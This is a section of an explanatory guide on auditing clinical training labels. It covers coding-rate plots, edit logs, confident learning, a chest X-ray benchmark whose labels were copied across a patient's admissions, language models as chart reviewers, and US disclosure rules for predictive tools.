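Another easy check is to plot each hospital's monthly share of stays with the label. The auditor then marks the dates when a payment rule changed or the hospital installed new software, and looks for jumps.

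At a hospital with 2,000 stays a month and a steady anemia coding rate of 5%, the monthly figure would usually vary by chance only between 4% and 6%. If it jumps to 8% in the month the hospital introduces a coding tool and stays there, the tool is a likely cause. The auditor can test this by plotting something the tool shouldn't affect, such as the share of patients with a low hemoglobin result. If the anemia coding rate jumps but the share with low hemoglobin doesn't, the patients probably haven't changed. The insurers who compared anemia codes with transfusions used the same logic, but test results would have been a better comparison.

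This method finds only changes, so a label that has always been wrong at the same rate produces a flat line. Software that spreads through a hospital over two years produces a slope that could be mistaken for the effect of an aging population. A real outbreak can also start in the same month as a new payment rule. Even after a clear jump, someone has to read charts from both periods to learn which codes were more accurate.

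### Who entered the value, and how

The best evidence for pre-filled fields is the edit history, which records whether someone typed a value, pasted it or left it alone, along with who they were and when they did it. In the pain score example, the history would separate the 600 zeros that nobody touched from the 280 that nurses entered. It would also show users who enter the same answer for every patient, and forms saved within two seconds of being opened.

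A record's log is easy to search once an engineer has extracted it, but research copies of the record usually leave it out. The log also can't show whether a nurse who left a pain score at zero had asked about pain, or whether an aide who typed "18" for respiratory rate had counted any breaths.

Some logs exist because federal rules required them. *Decision support interventions* (2024) sets out requirements from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the US certification program for record software. For guideline-based prompts, the software had to let clinicians give feedback and let the hospital export that feedback with the prompt, the action taken, the user, the date and the location. An auditor could use these records to find clinicians who dismiss every prompt, or prompts that everyone dismisses. Checks for drug interactions and allergies,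 which produce many of the overrides that developers train on, came under a separate heading.

### Letting a model flag suspect labels

Nobody can read the charts behind a million labels, so some developers use a model to pick out the ones that look wrong. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang described a widely used method in *Confident Learning* (2021). Applied to the pneumonia label, it has four steps:

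1. The developer divides the stays into several parts and trains a model on all but one part at a time. Each stay then has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
2. A program takes all the stays labeled positive and averages their predicted chance of pneumonia. It does the same for the negatives and their predicted chance of no pneumonia. These two averages are the thresholds.
3. The program flags a stay if the prediction for the opposite label reaches that label's threshold.
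4. The program uses the flagged stays to estimate how often each label is wrong, and ranks them for removal or review.

Suppose the thresholds are 60% for pneumonia and 95% for no pneumonia. A stay labeled negative with a 70% predicted chance of pneumonia is a suspected missed case. A stay labeled positive with a 97% predicted chance of no pneumonia is a suspected false positive.

The method needs only computing time, but it assumes that label errors are random. Suppose one hospital codes 80% of its pneumonia cases and another codes 40%, and each failed to code a patient who had an 87.5% chance of pneumonia. A model that has learned the two hospitals' habits would predict a 70% chance of a pneumonia code for the first patient and 35% for the second. Only the first would reach the 60% threshold, so the method would find fewer missed cases at the hospital that misses a larger share of them.

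Like some of the noise-robust methods, it can flag correct labels on patients with rare diseases. Reading the charts for the flagged stays, along with some unflagged ones, is safer than deleting the flagged stays automatically.

### Rebuilding the labels of a chest X-ray benchmark

*Provenance tracing* follows a label back to the entries and the rule that produced it. In November 2026, Bui, Tran and colleagues did this in *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* for a benchmark they had been using. It contained 29,083 chest X-rays of 10,479 patients from MIMIC, the public Boston database, with labels for eight diagnoses such as pneumonia, tuberculosis and scoliosis. The inputs were the image and 11 facts from the record, including age, heart rate and whether the patient had diabetes.

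To compare ways of training on rare diagnoses, the researchers scored models by F2, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts sensitivity four times as heavily as PPV. In the first results, models that used only the 11 facts seemed clearly better. They averaged 0.737 and scored highest for every diagnosis, while models that used only the image averaged 0.283.

The team then tried a lookup table, without any learning. For each test image, it searched the training and tuning data for an image with the same 11 values and copied that image's labels. It scored 0.717, almost as high as the best models.

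This worked because each patient had one set of 11 values and one set of labels, copied onto all of that patient's images, even those taken years apart. Very few patients had the same 11 values. The team split the data by image, so 76.9% of the test images belonged to patients who also appeared in the training or tuning data. A model could do well by recognizing the patient and repeating the labels.

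The published code didn't show how the labels had come about. To find out, the researchers retrieved all 75,339 of these patients' admissions, with 1.13 million diagnosis codes, and searched the code titles for keywords. They then tested which admissions would reproduce the released labels:

| Source of the codes | Patients whose eight labels all matched |
|---|---|
| First admission in the benchmark's file | 6,488 |
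| All admissions combined | 6,664 |
| Last admission in the benchmark's file | 10,477 |

The last rule reproduced the labels of all but two patients. The file wasn't in date order, so the last admission listed for a patient could come from any point in their history.

Only 36.0% of the images therefore carried labels from their own admission. Another 31.9% had labels from an earlier admission and 32.0% from a later one, which might describe an illness the patient didn't have yet. When the researchers applied the same keywords to each image's own admission, at least one label changed for 36.8% of the images. The labels for the rest didn't change, as one would expect if the patient had a lasting condition or none of the eight diagnoses.

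The keywords caused a separate problem:

| Label | Patients labeled positive | Share with a code for that disease | What else the keyword matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 315 | 11.1% | Reactions to a tuberculin test, past tuberculosis |
| Lung infection | 336 | 5.4% | Any title ending in "infection" |
| Lung cancer | 2,822 | 14.4% | Cancer in any organ |
| Fracture | 918 | 75.6% | Osteoporosis "without current pathological fracture" |

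The pneumonia label did better, at 89.5%, and the labels for bronchitis, arthritis and scoliosis were almost entirely consistent with their names. Labels could be wrong even when the hospital's coders made no mistake, because a text search could turn a patient correctly coded for a positive tuberculin test into a "tuberculosis" case.

Correcting the evaluation overturned the benchmark's conclusions. In a larger rerun, the models using the 11 facts scored 0.791 when the team split the data by image, but only 0.280 when no patient could appear in both training and testing. That is slightly below the 0.282 from marking every image positive. The models' AUROC fell from 0.960 to 0.592. The type of model that had scored highest in every comparison lost its advantage, and no method for handling rare diagnoses raised the average score by more than 0.01.

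To separate the effect of the labels from that of the split, the researchers kept the flawed split but took each image's labels from its own admission. The score fell to 0.421, so about three-quarters of the models' lead over a baseline that marks everything positive had come from the copied labels.

They also made a stricter set of labels, without history codes, test reactions and negated titles. With these and a proper split, the best image-only model reached an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.578 for the 11 facts. For lung cancer, its AUROC rose from 0.650 to 0.818 once the label covered only cancers that began in the lung or its airways. Some of that gain may come from the new target being easier to see on an X-ray. The image model's earlier training had also included 96.6% of these images, without labels. A second image model that hadn't been trained on them still beat the mark-everything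 score with the stricter labels, though by less.

The patient's earlier diagnoses predicted better than the images did. A rule that predicted any diagnosis coded at an earlier admission scored 0.337 with the stricter labels, while the best model trained on the benchmark's own inputs scored 0.245. The obvious reason is that some illnesses last, but it is impossible to tell from the codes alone whether an illness lasted or was coded at every admission out of habit.

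The audit required no chart reading, so it can't show whether the patients had the diseases in their codes. No clinician checked the stricter labels. Some results depend on very few patients, such as nine with scoliosis in each round of testing. The team also couldn't have looked for sudden changes in coding from month to month, because MIMIC shifts each patient's dates and gives the real year only to within a three-year period.

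Bui and colleagues also repeated the comparison with labels that a program had extracted from the radiologist's report on each X-ray. Splitting by image then raised the score of the 11 facts by only 0.021, which supports the view that copied labels had caused most of the inflation.

Labels taken from reports also contain errors. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, show a Boston X-ray that the same program labeled as pneumonia, although the report concluded "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia." Two radiologists checked a sample of such labels for the study and disagreed with a substantial number of them.

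### Language models as chart reviewers

A language model can avoid simple mistakes with negation, and it reads a note in seconds. *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records* reports that a model agreed closely with human reviewers on a well-defined task, cut the time by more than 90%, and found one outcome the reviewers had missed.

In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a model took about 16 seconds per radiation oncology note and matched 83.8% of the values in the test data. Some of the mismatches weren't the model's mistakes, since people who reviewed the test data found that about 7.5% of the routinely collected values were wrong.

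A mediocre reviewer can also have high accuracy. CIDRAP's *Study highlights potential use of artificial intelligence to aid in sepsis diagnosis* describes a model that listed symptoms from the admission notes of more than 93,000 patients in Massachusetts. Measured against one physician's reading of 303 notes, the model was 99.3% accurate. But its sensitivity was 69.7% and its positive predictive value was 68.4%, so it missed almost a third of the symptoms the physician found, and almost a third of those it listed were ones the physician hadn't found. These figures imply that only about 1% of the possible symptoms were present in a typical note, so a program that marked every symptom absent would have been about 99% accurate.

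Such a model would still be useful for choosing which charts people should read. Suppose it did equally well at finding pneumonia among the 95,000 negatives in the first example, with a sensitivity of 69.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%. It would flag about 1,700 stays, of which about 1,320 would be missed cases. Reading 1,700 negatives at random would turn up about 34 missed cases. The model would leave about 580 cases unflagged, so the auditor would still need a random sample to estimate how many there were.

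*Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) used both kinds of sample for a large collection of chest CT scans. Radiologists checked all 18 labels on 100 random reports. They also checked 100 labels on which the original dataset and a language model disagreed, half in each direction, and extra samples for the findings with the weakest agreement. The disagreements help show which source is more often right, but only the random sample can reveal errors that both sources share.

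*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used a model even earlier in the process, to check 1,047 test labels in a benchmark of medical calculations. The researchers used the result to decide whether a more expensive review was worth doing.

In many projects, a person corrects the model's answers instead of filling in a blank form. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, four clinicians each reviewed ten patients by hand and corrected a model's output for ten others. Each extracted value came with a link to its source in the notes. These links make false positives easy to catch, but they don't help a reviewer find information the model overlooked.

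Reviewers may also accept the model's answer too readily. *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework for Identification of Cutaneous Immune-Related Adverse Events* (2026) uses a design that can measure this. One group of reviewers looked for skin reactions to cancer treatment without a model's help, and another started from a model's assessment. The researchers compared both groups' answers with a specialist's judgment.

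The main limitation, even for better models, is that they work from the same copied and templated text as everyone else. If "moves all extremities" appears in six consecutive notes, a model given only those notes has no evidence against it. If the model is also given the nurses' notes and scan reports, it might detect a contradiction. The choice of documents therefore matters at least as much as the choice of model.

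To catch an examination that an AI scribe invented, the model would need the recording of the visit, which some scribes don't keep.

### What developers have to disclose

An outsider can't audit a label without knowing how the developer made it. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is the main standard for published research on prediction models, with a 27-item checklist. Researchers who follow it define the outcome and explain how and when they assessed it. Because it is guidance on reporting, a paper can comply by stating that its labels are unchecked billing codes. In the statement's glossary, "outcome", "target value" and "label" mean the same thing, which makes a gap between target and label harder to describe.

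The Food and Drug Administration is more demanding about evidence for drugs. Its 2024 guidance on health records and insurance claims asks companies to validate the definitions they use to find outcomes in such data, for example by checking them against medical records. But the guidance covers studies of drugs and biological products, not the prediction models that hospitals use.

From January 2025, US rules for certified health record software required vendors that supplied a predictive tool to give users 31 facts about it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). ONC's list included the tool's funding, intended use, known risks, criteria for choosing the training data, and performance. It did not require vendors to say what the model's label was, where it came from or how often it was wrong, so a vendor could have completed the list without mentioning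 that its sepsis labels came from hospital bills.

In October 2026 the government finalized a rule that ends the requirement for these "model cards" (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's review for Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. It also drops the duty to manage the risks of these tools, Nonalgorithmic reports.

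ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. Most public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the cards mainly helped the hospital staff who choose and monitor software. Nonalgorithmic adds that many of these tools fall outside FDA review.

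Hospitals lose little information about labels from the change, since the cards never had to include any. But they do lose a federal basis for asking how a vendor tested its model. A hospital can still ask about this in its contract, and it could ask for more than the old federal rule required: the exact labeling rule, the years it covers, and its PPV and sensitivity at each site.

### Matching the test to the artifact

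Whatever the label, an auditor should first write down the target, rebuild the label from its source entries and read the list of codes or phrases that count as positive. This takes days rather than months, and would have exposed the tuberculosis error. The next test depends on where the label came from:

1. **Diagnosis codes.** Plot their frequency by hospital and insurer around each change in payment rules or software, and compare it with a laboratory value or measurement. Then have readers who can't see the codes review both positives and negatives.
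2. **Overrides.** Have pharmacists or physicians judge a random sample of warnings, both overridden and accepted, without seeing how the clinician responded. Calculate the results separately for each type of warning.
3. **Copied notes.** Find the first note in which the sentence appeared, and check it against a scan, test result or drug record from that date.
4. **Default values and required fields.** Use the edit history to count the values that nobody changed on each ward. If there is no history, look for values that are implausibly common, and send someone to repeat a sample of the measurements at the bedside.
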